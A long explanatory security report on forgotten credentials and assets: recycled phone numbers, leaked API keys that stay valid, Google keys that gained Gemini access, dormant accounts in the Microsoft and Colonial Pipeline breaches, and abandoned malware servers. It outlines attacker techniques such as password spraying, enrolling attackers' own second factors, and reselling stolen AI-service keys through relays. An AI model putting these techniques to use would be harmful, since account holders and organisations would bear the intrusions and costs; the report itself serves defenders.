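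The database contains each disconnected number and the date of its latest permanent disconnection. A caller submits a number and a date on which it still belonged to the right person, such as the last successful call. Suppose a clinic last spoke to a patient on 1 March and the patient gave up the number on 10 April. If the clinic submits 1 March, the database returns "yes", meaning the number was disconnected after that date. If it submits 1 May, the database returns "no".

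The database is intended for companies that make large numbers of calls. The National Law Review describes it as a resource for debt collectors and telemarketers, who risk being sued under US law for calling the wrong person. The FCC protects them from liability when an error in the database caused the call. They lose that protection if they call a number after the database returns a "yes", according to FCC (2021) guidance.

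A website that texts login codes has the two things a query needs, the phone number and the date the user last entered a code correctly. It could run a query before sending a reset code and ask for other proof if the answer was "yes". Lee (2021), presenting the study at a conference, suggested that the FCC give such websites special access, because callers had to apply and each query cost a significant amount. This seems the most useful change available in the US, since it would protect people who have forgotten about an account.

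China has tried to deal with the online accounts linked to phone numbers. The Shanghai government's *How to prevent security risks when cancelling or changing your phone number* (2024) describes an official service that shows people how many internet accounts are linked to their number. According to Tropical Hainan (2026), a local website, this service works only while the number is active. The site also reports that since around 2024 a second service has let the new holder of a number remove the previous holder's links. The second service protects the previous holder only if the new one is honest enough to use it.

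### Evidence from other countries

The Princeton measurement is the only one of its kind. In August 2026 the technology site Notebookcheck reported in *Your old phone number still opens your accounts* that it had found no German equivalent from any university, consumer group or government agency. The Princeton figures are six years old and cover two carriers, and the websites may have changed their recovery rules since then.

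The best evidence from elsewhere is a July 2024 survey of 15,220 members of Which?'s online panel (Which?, 2024). One in ten had changed their mobile number within the past decade. Of those, only half had updated it everywhere that mattered, and one in ten had updated it nowhere. The answers are self-reported, and people won't report accounts they have forgotten, so the true share with an outdated number somewhere is probably higher. A third of those surveyed did not know that companies reuse numbers.

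Some people lose a number without meaning to. British mobile networks can cut off pay-as-you-go customers after a period without use, and four of the networks that answered Which? send the warning by text to the unused number. This is like emailing a renewal notice to an address at the expiring domain. In South Africa, a customer who had lost a number to recycling told Daily Maverick (2023) that getting it back would require a police clearance, among other things.

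### Current US guidance on text-message codes

NIST still allows services to send login codes by text. But in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) codes sent over the phone network are the only login method with "restricted" status, meaning that a service may use it only if it accepts the risk and takes extra steps. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* sets out four:

- offer users at least one unrestricted alternative;
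- tell them about the risks of text codes and about the alternatives;
- cover any additional risks to users in its risk assessment;
- have a plan for moving away from text codes if NIST stops accepting them.

NIST also says services should consider warning signs, such as a new SIM card or a transfer to another carrier, before sending a code. It does not list reassignment to a new subscriber, but that would normally involve a new SIM card too, so a service that learns of SIM changes from carriers might detect it.

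The rules on recovery do more against recycled numbers. Accounts that require two factors can no longer be recovered with one code alone. The user must also present a code obtained in a different way, such as one saved on paper, log in with a remaining factor, or prove their identity again. A texted code and an emailed code do not count as different ways, which is sensible because 139 of the 259 Princeton numbers led to an account with Google, Yahoo or AOL. All three provide email, and someone who got into the mailbox could collect both codes. Accounts that need only a password can still be recovered with a single texted code, which expires after 10 minutes, but a new subscriber could read it immediately. The guidelines are written for government services, and private companies can ignore them.

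### Why carriers reuse numbers

Domain registries could retire every expired name permanently. There are more than 3,000 trillion possible names of ten letters and digits, so anyone who needs a domain can make up a new one. Registries release old names because people want to buy them. Google has a similarly large supply of email addresses and never gives an old address to a new user.

The supply of phone numbers is limited. US numbers have ten digits, which allows about 6.4 billion, and 860 million were in use in 2018. Carriers receive numbers in blocks of 1,000 or 10,000, which leaves many idle. If all the unused numbers were available, they could replace the 35 million disconnected each year for more than 150 years without reuse. With block allocation, the administrators expected in 2021 to run out of blocks around 2050, even with reuse. Adding a digit would be very expensive because many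 automated devices can dial only ten.

The need to reuse numbers varies by country. Germany's regulator lists about 430 million free mobile numbers, against 106.4 million SIM profiles in active use, so Notebookcheck concludes that German carriers reuse numbers for convenience. They could retire many old numbers, or at least hold them for much longer. US carriers have fewer spare numbers, so the services that rely on the numbers must provide most of the remedy there.

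Those services can treat a number as temporary. WhatsApp, which identifies its users by phone number, regards a number as possibly reassigned after 45 days without activity. *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025) counted about 3.5 billion accounts on the service. The 45-day limit suits an app that people open every day, but a bank can't learn anything from 45 days of inactivity by a customer who logs in twice a year. It would need to check with the carrier or a database.

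Other services still treat a texted code as proof that the user is the same person as before. *Garmin Messenger is placing too much trust in SMS verification* (Keverenge, October 2026) reported that a user installed Garmin's messaging app on a second phone, entered their number and a texted code, and saw all their old conversations return without a password. The user tested this with their own current number, so nobody has shown that it works for a recycled one, but a new subscriber would have everything the app required. Garmin had not confirmed a fix.

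## Leaked keys that still work years later: the GitGuardian retests

An API key is not reassigned like a disconnected phone number, and it keeps working until someone cancels it or it expires. Many keys have no expiry date. Developers often publish keys by accident in code they upload to GitHub. The main measurements of how long these keys keep working come from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025) and *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, searches public GitHub code for them and retests old ones each year to see whether they still work.

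GitGuardian's software recognises some credentials by their format, since many services start all their keys with a fixed prefix. It finds others, such as passwords, by analysing the surrounding code. Where a service allows it, the company then checks whether the service accepts the credential. The retests cover only credentials that passed this check when they first leaked, more than 115,000 in the 2025 edition.

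GitGuardian counted 28,649,024 new leaks in 2025, which it describes as a 34% rise. The previous edition had put the 2024 total at 23,770,171, and measured from that figure the rise would be only 21%. The company has since improved its filter for false alarms and rerun it on older data, which cut the 2024 total to about 21 million. A change of software therefore moved the count by a tenth. The retest results are more solid, because they depend on whether a service accepts the key:

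| Year the key leaked | Share still working in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

In January 2025 nearly 70% of the 2022 keys still worked, so holders cancelled only about one in twelve of those over the following year. By contrast, 23% of the keys that leaked during 2025 had stopped working by January 2026, when the average one had been public for about six months. Holders who cancel a leaked key mostly do it early, and a key that still works after a year will probably work for several more. If the recent rate continues, half of the 2022 keys will still work in late 2028.

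The percentages do not cover passwords to private systems, which outsiders cannot test. GitGuardian also estimates that about 10% of working keys open only unimportant systems, such as test systems. A live product may still use a working key, and an outsider who tests the key cannot tell whether it has been abandoned.

The leaked credentials that GitGuardian lists as still working include logins for MongoDB, MySQL and PostgreSQL databases and keys for Google Cloud, AWS and Tencent Cloud. Cloud keys made up just under 10% of the surviving leaks from 2023 and almost 16% of those from 2024, while database logins fell from over 13% to under 7%. These shares partly reflect how often each kind leaks. MongoDB logins, for example, were the most commonly leaked kind on public GitHub in 2024, so they would be prominent among the survivors even if holders cancelled them at an ordinary rate.

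### Checks by other researchers

GitGuardian has a commercial reason to make leaked keys look alarming. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) provide an academic check in *Keys on Doormats*. They searched about 10 million websites, loading each page as a browser would, and found 1,748 working keys to 14 services. One belonged to a bank that regulators class as critical to the global financial system. The team found candidates with TruffleHog, a free scanner from GitGuardian's competitor Truffle Security, and counted a key only if the service accepted it. Archived copies of the pages showed that the keys had been visible for 12 months on average. The longest had been there 60 months, as far back as the team looked.

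The kinds of keys that lasted longest were different from those on GitGuardian's list. Keys for Bitly, a link shortener, and Slack, a chat service, stayed visible longer than cloud keys. The team could not say whether developers or the cloud companies were responsible for the difference.

The team then emailed the websites' owners and kept testing. Of 1,175 working keys, 865 still worked after two weeks and 660 (56%) after 172 days, compared with GitGuardian's 77% for recent leaks. Many owners only deleted the key from the page. Within two weeks half of the exposures had gone, but only 26% of the keys had stopped working. A key deleted from a page still works for anyone who copied it, and old versions of the page remain in web archives. Some keys later reappeared, probably because developers republished them by accident, and the number visible rose from 706 after two weeks to 1,019 by day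 172.

Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* gives a higher survival rate. In autumn 2025 the company found more than 22,000 working credentials on GitLab and Bitbucket, two other code-hosting sites, and told users and the services concerned. Six months later 80.9% still worked. *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) describes the company's August 2026 retest of 10,616 leaked AWS keys, 88% of which still worked. The 768 keys in the title belonged to companies and gave full control of their AWS accounts. The median working key was five years old, but this figure is less certain than the 88% because the researchers could read the creation dates of only 2,903 of the 9,308 working keys, according to eSecurity Planet's *Thousands of Leaked AWS Access Keys Are Still Active* (2026).

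Academic researchers had seen the same neglect in 2018, when they followed newly leaked credentials on GitHub for 16 days. At the end, 81% were still in the published code, and no developer who had removed a credential had also erased it from the project's history.

### Why holders leave old keys working

Of the developers whose leaks Truffle Security traced on GitLab and Bitbucket, 63.7% did nothing. The most common attempted fix, in a third of the repositories with working keys, was to replace the key in the file with a placeholder. This does not help, because version control keeps every earlier version of the file, and anyone can look up the old key there.

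Of the 53 website owners who acknowledged the warning from Demir and colleagues, 39 had not known about the exposure. One owner traced it to a former developer's mistake, which had survived because the company built its current platform from a copy of the old code.

An AWS access key has no expiry date, so nothing forces a company to review it. The key will still open the account after the company has retired the application and deleted its code. Demirkapi points out in *Secrets and Shadows* that AWS itself warns against permanent keys, but that programs running outside AWS have needed one to request temporary keys. AWS now offers outside systems another way to get temporary keys, but somebody has to set it up, and nobody is maintaining a forgotten program. Often the person who created the key has changed jobs and no one else is responsible for it.

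GitGuardian mainly attributes the failure to cancel leaked keys to fear of breaking something. Developers copy a key into build systems, other repositories and ready-made software images, and share it with other teams and suppliers. Cancelling it cuts off all of these at once, and usually nobody has a list of them, so leaving the key alone looks safest. The website study offers some support for this. The most popular sites cancelled their keys less often than moderately popular ones, perhaps because they used the same key in more places. The least popular sites also cancelled less often, more likely because they lacked staff.

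### Expiry dates and automatic reports

Website security certificates give an idea of how much a fixed expiry date helps. Each certificate has a private key that the site is supposed to keep secret. In 2025 GitGuardian and Google compared a million leaked private keys with the public records of certificates. About 45,000 of the keys belonged to a trusted certificate, and half of those had a valid certificate when they leaked. By September 2025 only 2,600 of the certificates were still valid. Most of the others had presumably expired, whether or not anyone had noticed the leak.

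For the rest, GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations, and fewer than 10% responded. The researchers then reported the certificates to the companies that had issued them, and those companies revoked them all.

A drawback of expiry dates is that an unmaintained program stops working when its key expires, as would an abandoned AI agent. One organisation told GitGuardian that it gives its keys two-year lives because its software cannot warn it before they expire. In effect, it accepted a longer period of exposure to avoid a surprise outage.

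GitHub automatically reports some leaked keys to their issuers. Services tell GitHub what their keys look like, and GitHub checks every public code change for matches. AWS keys leaked on GitHub are about four times as likely to be cancelled as those leaked on GitLab and Bitbucket, according to Truffle Security. Whether a reported key stops working depends on the issuer. Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure disable leaked keys, notify the holder, or both. AWS quarantines them, but the quarantine still permits many damaging actions, according to The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work*. Truffle Security found quarantined keys among those that worked in August 2026.

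GitHub can also block code that contains a recognisable key before the code becomes public. Leaks of OpenAI keys fell sharply after GitHub turned this on by default in early 2024. New services are slower to benefit, and in 2025 GitGuardian found 113,000 leaked keys for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

### How quickly strangers try a leaked key

Researchers use decoy keys to measure how quickly attackers act. A decoy looks like an ordinary AWS key but gives no access, and trying it triggers an alert. Truffle Security published decoys on GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket. Within an hour, strangers had tried the GitHub key 43 times and the GitLab key twice. Nobody tried the Bitbucket key in 48 hours. GitHub is the easiest of the three to watch because it publishes a live feed of new code.

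Not all of those 43 attempts were hostile. Security companies, including GitGuardian, also test leaked keys. When a contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center posted decoys on GitHub, alerts arrived within minutes, but a single company triggered almost all of them. The same contributor also hid a decoy in the code of a shopping website, where the first attempt came only after several days.

CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026), from a small research blog, reports how quickly thieves used decoy keys from an AI server that the researcher left exposed for five days in May 2026. The first theft came on the second day. In six cases the key was used 30 to 105 seconds after it was taken, which is too fast for a person to do by hand. In a seventh the delay was 37 minutes. One program then spent six minutes testing whether the key could read stored files, send email or send notifications.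 Other machines were still trying a stolen key 17 hours after the server had shut down. These times come from seven thefts on one server, so the range is only a rough guide.

*How an Exposed AWS Access Key Can Lead to Full Account Takeover* (Rudgers, 2026) describes a real intrusion that was nearly as quick. Attackers found AWS keys in a public storage bucket and had full control of the account in under ten minutes.

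Suppose, then, that a developer publishes a powerful AWS key on GitHub and nobody at the company is watching. Putting these measurements end to end gives roughly this timetable:

| Time since publication | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 seconds | An automatic system could have cancelled the key, going by Truffle Security's demonstration with a GitHub token |
| 5 minutes | Scanners have found the key, by Truffle Security's estimate |
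| 7 minutes | The thief's software has tested it |
| 17 minutes | An intruder as fast as the one Rudgers describes controls the account |
| 14 days | 26% of keys are dead, if owners respond to a warning as they did for Demir and colleagues |
| 172 days | 44% of keys are dead |
| 3 to 4 years | 36% of keys are dead, going by GitGuardian's retest of 2022 leaks |

The rows come from different experiments with different kinds of key, but the gap between them is too wide for that to matter. An intruder who needs 17 minutes and has 172 days has almost 15,000 times as long as necessary. Even a diligent person reading email is too slow, and only the automatic system in the first row beats the scanners.

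Many keys leaked in 2022 still work, even though strangers try newly leaked keys within minutes. Holders probably cancel a key once a theft has cost them money, so the keys that still work would mostly be ones that thieves found useless or used without being noticed. None of the retests measured how many had been misused.

### Google keys that gained access to Gemini

A harmless API key can become dangerous even if nobody changes it. For more than a decade, Google told developers that certain API keys were not secrets. To put a Google map on a website, a developer pasted a key into the page, where any visitor could read it. Google used the key mainly to identify which project to bill. In February 2026, Leon showed in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that many of these keys also gave access to Gemini, Google's AI model.

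A developer created a key for a map and published it, as instructed. Later, perhaps years later, a colleague switched on Gemini in the same Google Cloud project. A key worked by default with every service switched on in its project, so the old map key now worked with Gemini too, and Google sent no warning. Anyone who copied the key from the page could read files that the company had uploaded to Gemini, or use the model at the company's expense.

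Leon, of Truffle Security, searched a November 2025 archive of web pages and found 2,863 working keys of this kind. Some belonged to banks, security companies and Google. One of Google's keys had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. Such a key might be long forgotten, but its project could not be entirely abandoned, because somebody had to switch Gemini on.

When Leon reported the problem in November 2025, Google first replied that the system was working as intended. After he sent examples from Google's own websites, it asked for the full list and began blocking the exposed keys from Gemini. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) reports that Google began blocking dormant keys on 7 May 2026, and that on 19 June Gemini started refusing keys that weren't restricted to particular services. Google planned to stop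 accepting the old type of key for Gemini by September and replace it with a new type that works only with Gemini by default. Once that happens, a map key can no longer become an AI key by accident. Developers can still publish one of the new keys by mistake, but Google has built in a fast response to leaked ones.

### Theft of AI model access

AI companies charge for each request, so a thief with a stolen key can run up a bill in someone else's name. GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked credentials for AI services in 2025, 81% more than the year before. Truffle Security collected reports from people whose Gemini keys strangers had used. One developer on Reddit reported $82,000 in charges within 48 hours, a small business owner in Canada reported a $10,000 bill, and another developer put the cost at $1 million. These are the victims' own accounts, and the largest comes only from a message in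 a chat group, but anyone who copies a key from a web page could run up such a bill.

Some thieves use the model themselves. GitGuardian mentions attackers who ran disreputable chat services on a victim's cloud account. Others resell access through a relay server loaded with stolen keys. Customers pay the seller and send their requests to the relay, which adds one of the keys to each request and forwards it to the AI company. The customers never see a key, and if a key's owner cancels it, the relay can switch to another. The security company Sysdig described such a relay in 2024.

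In January 2025, Microsoft announced a lawsuit against a group it later named Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, the group gathered customers' credentials from public sources, used them to enter AI services, and altered what the services would produce. It then sold access, with instructions for making illicit content, including fake sexual images of celebrities. A customer whose credentials are stolen this way pays for the requests and may also have to explain to the AI company why its account produced the images.

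Account holders often learn of the theft only when the charges arrive. A thief can therefore use a stolen key longest if the account's bills are paid automatically and nobody checks them.

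## Unused accounts as a way in: the Microsoft breach of 2023–24

An intruder without a leaked key can sometimes guess the password of an abandoned account. A Russian state group did this to Microsoft in late November 2023, then read some of its executives' email. The company's security team noticed on 12 January 2024, and Microsoft (2024) disclosed the breach a week later.

Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard, and other security companies call it APT29 or Cozy Bear. The US and UK governments identify it as part of the SVR, the Russian intelligence service behind the SolarWinds attack of 2020.

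### From a test account to executives' mail

The account had no second login factor and belonged to an old test tenant that ran no live product. A tenant is an organisation's own area in Microsoft's cloud, with its own users and settings.

An attacker who tries thousands of passwords on one account usually gets locked out. In a password spray, the attacker instead tries a few likely passwords on many accounts. According to the technical explanation Microsoft published later in January, Midnight Blizzard took extra precautions. It chose a limited number of accounts, made few attempts, and sent those attempts through home internet connections so that they looked like ordinary users' traffic. The Stack noted that Microsoft has not revealed the password or how many guesses it took.

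The group used its login to a test tenant to find and take over an old test application that had high-level access to Microsoft's corporate systems. The application used OAuth, a standard that lets a program access data under permissions someone has granted it, without that person's password. Microsoft did not name the application or explain why a test application needed such access.

The group then created applications of its own, and a new user account to approve them in the corporate environment. It used the old test application to give the new ones a role that opens mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. The new applications logged in and collected the mail. Microsoft's advice to other organisations covers most of the measures that could have interrupted this:

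| What the group did | What would have stopped or exposed it |
|---|---|
| Guessed the password of an old test account | A second login factor, or somebody disabling the account |
| Took over an old test application | Deleting the application, or withdrawing its access, when testing ended |
| Created new applications and a user to approve them | An alert when a user approves an unknown application |
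| Gave the new applications a role that opens mailboxes | An alert on that role, or a limit on which mailboxes each application can open |
| Collected mail | An alert when an application suddenly reads a lot of mail |

The alerts would have helped only if someone had read them and acted in time, and an intruder with enough access might have removed the mailbox limit. Disabling the account or deleting the application would have closed the route without any need for monitoring.

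Midnight Blizzard took mail from a very small percentage of Microsoft's corporate accounts, including those of senior leaders and of staff in cybersecurity and legal roles. It seems to have begun by looking for what Microsoft knew about the group. In January the company had seen no evidence that the group had reached its source code, but in March Microsoft (2024) reported that the group had used information from the stolen mail to get into some source code repositories and internal systems. The mail contained secrets that customers had sent to Microsoft, so the company had to warn them. In February the group increased its password sprays as much as tenfold.

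Microsoft stressed that no flaw in its products had caused the breach. It also said that company policy would require a second login factor if the same team set up the tenant today. Evidently nobody had applied that policy to the existing tenant. Microsoft promised to immediately apply its current standards to its older systems, even where this disrupted its business.

### The unused VPN account at Colonial Pipeline

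Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 29 April 2021, criminals logged in to its network with an employee's username and password. They used an old VPN profile that did not ask for a one-time code, according to the *Prepared Statement* (2021) written for Congress by Carmakal, an executive of Mandiant, the security company that investigated the attack.

Eight days later, shortly before 5 am on 7 May, an employee found a ransom note on one of the company's computers. By 6:10 am Colonial had shut all 5,500 miles of its pipeline. The malware had encrypted office systems, and the company shut the pipeline because it feared the malware would spread to the systems that control it. Colonial began restarting the pipeline on the evening of 12 May. It paid a ransom of $4.4 million, of which federal officials recovered $2.3 million, according to Utility Dive.

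In *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021), Colonial's chief executive described the VPN profile as "not intended to be in use". Bloomberg Law's *Hackers Breached Colonial Pipeline Using Compromised Password* (2021) reported that the account itself was no longer in use. The difference matters a little because, if the employee still worked at Colonial, the company had forgotten only an old way of connecting, which a review of departed staff would not have found.

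The password was probably less of a weak point than the one at Microsoft. Blount told senators that it was complicated and that remote access normally also required a code from a security token, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Portman Presses President and CEO of Colonial Pipeline on Gaps in Cybersecurity*. But TechTarget's *Mandiant Compromised Colonial Pipeline password was reused* reported that the password had also been used on another website. The criminals may have found it in a leak from there. Carmakal was not certain of this, Governing reported, but his team found no sign that anyone had tricked the employee into revealing it.

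Colonial and Microsoft each had stronger login rules for their current systems but left an older way in that those rules didn't cover. Intruders therefore have reason to look for old accounts even when they know nothing about the people who used them.

### Who enrols the second factor

Intruders also like unused accounts because nobody is there to notice an odd login, as described in MITRE's catalogue. The usual warnings are much less useful too, because a "Was this you?" message goes to a mailbox nobody reads, and software that compares a login with the user's habits has no recent habits to go on.

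Requiring a second factor may not protect an unused account, because many login systems ask each user to enrol a phone or other device at the next login after the requirement begins. Security Affairs' *Russia-linked Cozy Bear uses evasive techniques to target Microsoft 365 users* quotes Mandiant's explanation that anyone who knows the username and password can enrol from any location and device. An employee who works every day will normally enrol within hours or days, but on an unused account enrolment stays open until somebody completes it.

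Mandiant found in 2022 that APT29 had guessed passwords for a list of mailboxes and got into an account that someone had set up but never used. Microsoft's login system then prompted the group to enrol a second factor. Enrolling let the group connect to the organisation's VPN, Duo reported. The second factor also kept everyone else out, including the account's intended owner.

If an administrator had only turned on the multi-factor authentication requirement for Microsoft's old test account, Midnight Blizzard might have been able to enrol its own device. To prevent that, someone would have had to enrol a device first, and a person who looked at the account closely enough to do so might well have disabled it instead.

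Removing an unused account from one system can create an opening if the account still works in another. CISA's *Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Actors Gain Network Access by Exploiting Default Multifactor Authentication* describes an intrusion at a non-governmental organisation that began as early as May 2021. The organisation used Duo, a second-factor service, alongside Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing staff accounts. Duo had dropped one account after long inactivity, but the account still worked in Active Directory and had a simple password. The intruders guessed the password, then enrolled their own device in Duo, whose default settings allowed this for dormant accounts.

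They then exploited a flaw in Windows to become administrators and changed a file so that the second-factor software could no longer contact Duo's servers. Because the software by default let users in when it could not reach the server, this removed the second factor from every active account on the Windows network. The intruders went on to the organisation's cloud storage and email. CISA advises disabling inactive accounts in every system.

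Attackers were still getting past second factors in the first quarter of 2026 by registering their own devices on accounts they had already compromised, Cisco Talos's incident-response team found, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Talos recommends that staff enrol devices through the helpdesk. This is better than letting whoever logs in first enrol one, provided the helpdesk checks who is asking. npm's support team lifted the block on a stranger's password reset after receiving only a plain message.

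### Forced password resets

In February 2024 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the US, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published an advisory on the same Russian group, *SVR Cyber Actors Adapt Tactics for Initial Cloud Access* (available on the website of the US agency CISA). According to the advisory, the group targeted dormant accounts of people who had left an organisation. It also sprayed passwords at service accounts, which run software and have no human user to respond to a second-factor prompt.

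Defenders who discover an intrusion often force every user to choose a new password. The agencies saw the group log in to inactive accounts after such a reset, follow the instructions, and choose the new passwords itself. This got the group back into networks that the defenders had just removed it from.

A forced password reset works only if the rightful user is the next to log in. Suppose an intruder knows the passwords of two accounts, one belonging to an accountant who logs in every morning and the other to a colleague who left two years ago. The morning after the reset, the accountant picks a new password and the one the intruder knows stops working. The former colleague never logs in, so the intruder can pick the new password at any time. Disabling inactive accounts before the reset prevents this. Administrators could also set random new passwords and give them only to people whose identity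 they have checked.

### How many intrusions start with a dormant account

Incident-response companies record how intruders get in, but they mostly group all misuse of logins together. The figures below come from Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) and a quarterly review by Cisco Talos (2026).

| Source | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
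| Sophos | 661 cases, November 2024 to October 2025; 84% from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees | 67% had a cause related to logins, such as a stolen or guessed password |
| Palo Alto Networks | More than 750 major incidents in 2025, at large organisations | 65% of first entries relied on such methods |
| Cisco Talos | Second quarter of 2026; number of cases not published | 65% involved abuse of the login process, up from 35% the quarter before |

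Sophos and Talos give no separate figure for dormant accounts, and Palo Alto Networks gives none in its headline numbers. In the Sophos data, dormant accounts would mostly fall under guessed passwords (16% of cases) or compromised credentials of unknown origin (42%), which puts a rough ceiling of 58% on their share. The real share is probably far lower, since most accounts that intruders use belong to people who still work at the organization.

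The Talos increase is weak evidence about dormant accounts. Phishing, in which the attacker tricks a user into giving up a login, started more than half of the cases where Talos could determine the entry point, and it needs a user who reads email. Several of the other methods Talos lists, such as sending approval requests until a tired user accepts one, also need an active user, but self-enrolled devices do not.

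Better figures may be hard to get. To show that an account had been idle, investigators need login records from before the attack. Sophos often found none, partly because some firewalls keep records for only seven days, or even 24 hours. Talos found inadequate logging in 42% of its cases. Missing records are also why Sophos's category of unknown origin is so large, and the credentials in those cases may have been stolen long before anyone used them.

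There is slightly more evidence on unused access than on unused accounts. Palo Alto Networks examined more than 680,000 identities in cloud systems, including both people and software, and found that 99% had more permissions than they needed. Some of those permissions had gone unused for at least 60 days. This figure does not measure dormant accounts, since an account with an unused permission may be in daily use. But it suggests that few organisations remove access once they have granted it, which is how attackers could still use a test application at Microsoft to reach corporate mail.

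### The Salesloft Drift tokens

Palo Alto Networks also describes a case it recently investigated, in which attackers compromised Drift, a Salesloft sales tool. Many businesses had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. The attackers obtained the OAuth tokens that Drift used for these connections and took data through them. The traffic looked like Drift's normal automatic activity.

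When one affected organisation later reviewed its Salesforce account, it found nearly 100 other outside tools connected to it, many of them dormant, unmonitored or owned by former employees. Palo Alto Networks does not say that the organisation had forgotten about Drift, so the case is better evidence of how many forgotten connections can build up than of an attack through one. But each tool had its own standing permission, and a break-in at any of the suppliers could have exposed the same records.

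Disabling a former employee's account may not cut off the OAuth applications that person approved. Microsoft warns that intruders can use such applications to keep their access after losing the account they first used. Whoever handles a departure therefore has to look for these applications, as well as keys and accounts at outside services.

### Automatic disabling and emergency accounts

The joint advisory recommends disabling accounts when people leave and reviewing the rest regularly. An organisation can automate part of this with a rule that disables any account nobody has logged in to for, say, 90 days. The rule works even if everyone has forgotten the account, and it would have disabled the former colleague's account in the example above long before the reset.

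The rule has gaps. It has to cover every system to avoid repeating the mistake at the organisation that used Duo. It usually counts days since the last successful login, so an intruder who logs in before the limit resets the count and makes the account look active. It would also miss an abandoned AI agent that keeps logging in. The rule may not cover test tenants like Microsoft's.

An inactivity rule can also disable accounts that are idle on purpose. Many organisations keep one or two emergency accounts, often called break-glass accounts, for when normal logins fail, perhaps because the second-factor service is down. These accounts have wide powers, and administrators may exempt them from some login rules so that the same failure cannot lock them out. The rule would disable them during a year without emergencies, and the administrators would find out during an outage. It could also disable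 the service account of software that runs once a year, for example to produce a tax report.

Exempting emergency accounts without other safeguards would leave powerful, idle accounts in place, which intruders look for. It is safer to keep the exemption list short, protect each account with a physical security key that is already enrolled and locked away, and test each login on a fixed schedule.

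Any other login should raise an alarm. The joint advisory suggests the same for canary accounts, which are decoys made to look like service accounts. No real program uses them, so any login to one is almost certainly an intruder's. An emergency account can also reveal intruders if somebody is on duty to receive the alert.

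## Malware left without a controller: the PlugX sinkhole

Attackers also abandon infrastructure. A hacking group that the FBI says works for the Chinese government released a worm that spreads by USB drive and takes instructions from one fixed IP address. The group gave up the address, but the worm kept spreading. In September 2023, two researchers at the French security company Sekoia took over the address for $7.

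The worm is a variant of PlugX, a program for controlling other people's computers that Chinese state-linked groups have used for more than 15 years. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) describes how it spreads through USB drives. The worm moves a drive's files into a hidden folder and leaves a shortcut in view. When someone opens the shortcut, the files appear as expected, but the worm also copies itself to the computer and sets itself to run at every start. It then infects other drives plugged into the computer and contacts the command server for instructions.

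Szappanos's *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road* reported outbreaks of the variant in Papua New Guinea, Ghana, Mongolia, Zimbabwe and Nigeria. Sekoia noticed that every sample contacted the same IP address, and found on 21 September 2023 that nothing answered there. Hosting companies rent out servers with IP addresses, so an address can pass to a new customer after the previous customer leaves.

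Sekoia expected a few thousand victims, according to The Record, but its server received about 1,000 requests per second. Over six months, more than 2.5 million IP addresses in over 170 countries contacted it, with 90,000 to 100,000 on a typical day. Aimé and Meslay still don't know what the worm was for. They considered a link to Chinese investments in foreign ports and railways, but found this hard to judge because China invests in so many places.

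Sekoia had turned the address into a sinkhole, a server run by defenders that receives the traffic meant for a command server. A sinkhole's operator can count the infected machines, warn their owners or, with some malware, send commands. PlugX did not check signatures, so it accepted commands from whoever held the address. It encrypted its messages, but part of the key was in the worm and the server supplied the rest.

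### Domain lists that malware generates

If criminals control malware through a single fixed address, defenders can take it over. Some malware therefore calculates a new list of domain names every day or week. For example, each infected machine might turn the date into a string of ten letters and try that name as a domain. All the machines arrive at the same name without communicating, and the criminals only have to register it in time. But anyone who extracts the calculation from the malware can work out next month's names and register them first.

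Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, made it expensive to register every domain name the malware might contact. By 2009 its newer versions generated 50,000 names a day, or about 18 million a year, and the criminals needed only one that worked. *Your Botnet is My Botnet*, by Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, calculated that registering them all at market prices would cost between $91.3 million and $182.5 million a year.

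Defenders needed the registries' help to compete with the worm's controllers. Microsoft, several registries and other organisations formed the Conficker Working Group, which took over domain names before the controllers could use them. Taking names in advance is now common. *Cracking the Wall of Confinement* (Alowaisheq, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studied 608,557 sinkholed domains and found that defenders had taken 64% of them before any criminal use. Nearly all of those were generated names.

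The WannaCry attack of May 2017, which encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded payment, stopped after Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered a domain that nobody had owned before. Each copy of WannaCry tried to reach this long, meaningless domain name before doing any damage, and shut down if it got an answer. Its developers probably added the check to detect researchers' test systems, which often answer every request. Hutchins had registered the name to watch the traffic and did not expect to stop the attack. The domain could not restore files already encrypted, and it protects other machines only while someone keeps it registered and online.

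### What a controller sees: Torpig

In January 2009 Stone-Gross and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, took over Torpig, malware that stole bank details, by registering domain names that the malware generated to contact its controllers. The criminals had not registered their weekly domains far in advance, so the team bought the names for three weeks. The team kept control for only ten days, because the criminals still controlled Mebroot, the program that had installed Torpig, and used it to send out a version that generated different names.

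Every 20 minutes, each infected machine uploaded the data it had stolen. The team collected almost 70 GB, including logins for 8,310 accounts at 410 financial institutions and 1,660 card numbers. Thirty of the card numbers came from one victim, a call-centre agent who worked from home and typed in customers' details. At the black-market prices of the time, the bank and card data collected in ten days was worth between $83,000 and $8.3 million.

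The team had to answer the infected machines, because any that got no reply would have moved on to domains the criminals already held. Its reply acknowledged the data and requested nothing more. The team encrypted the stolen data and worked with internet providers and US authorities to notify victims. The operation looked criminal to one registrar, which suspended the team's main domain after an abuse complaint, but a backup domain kept the sinkhole running.

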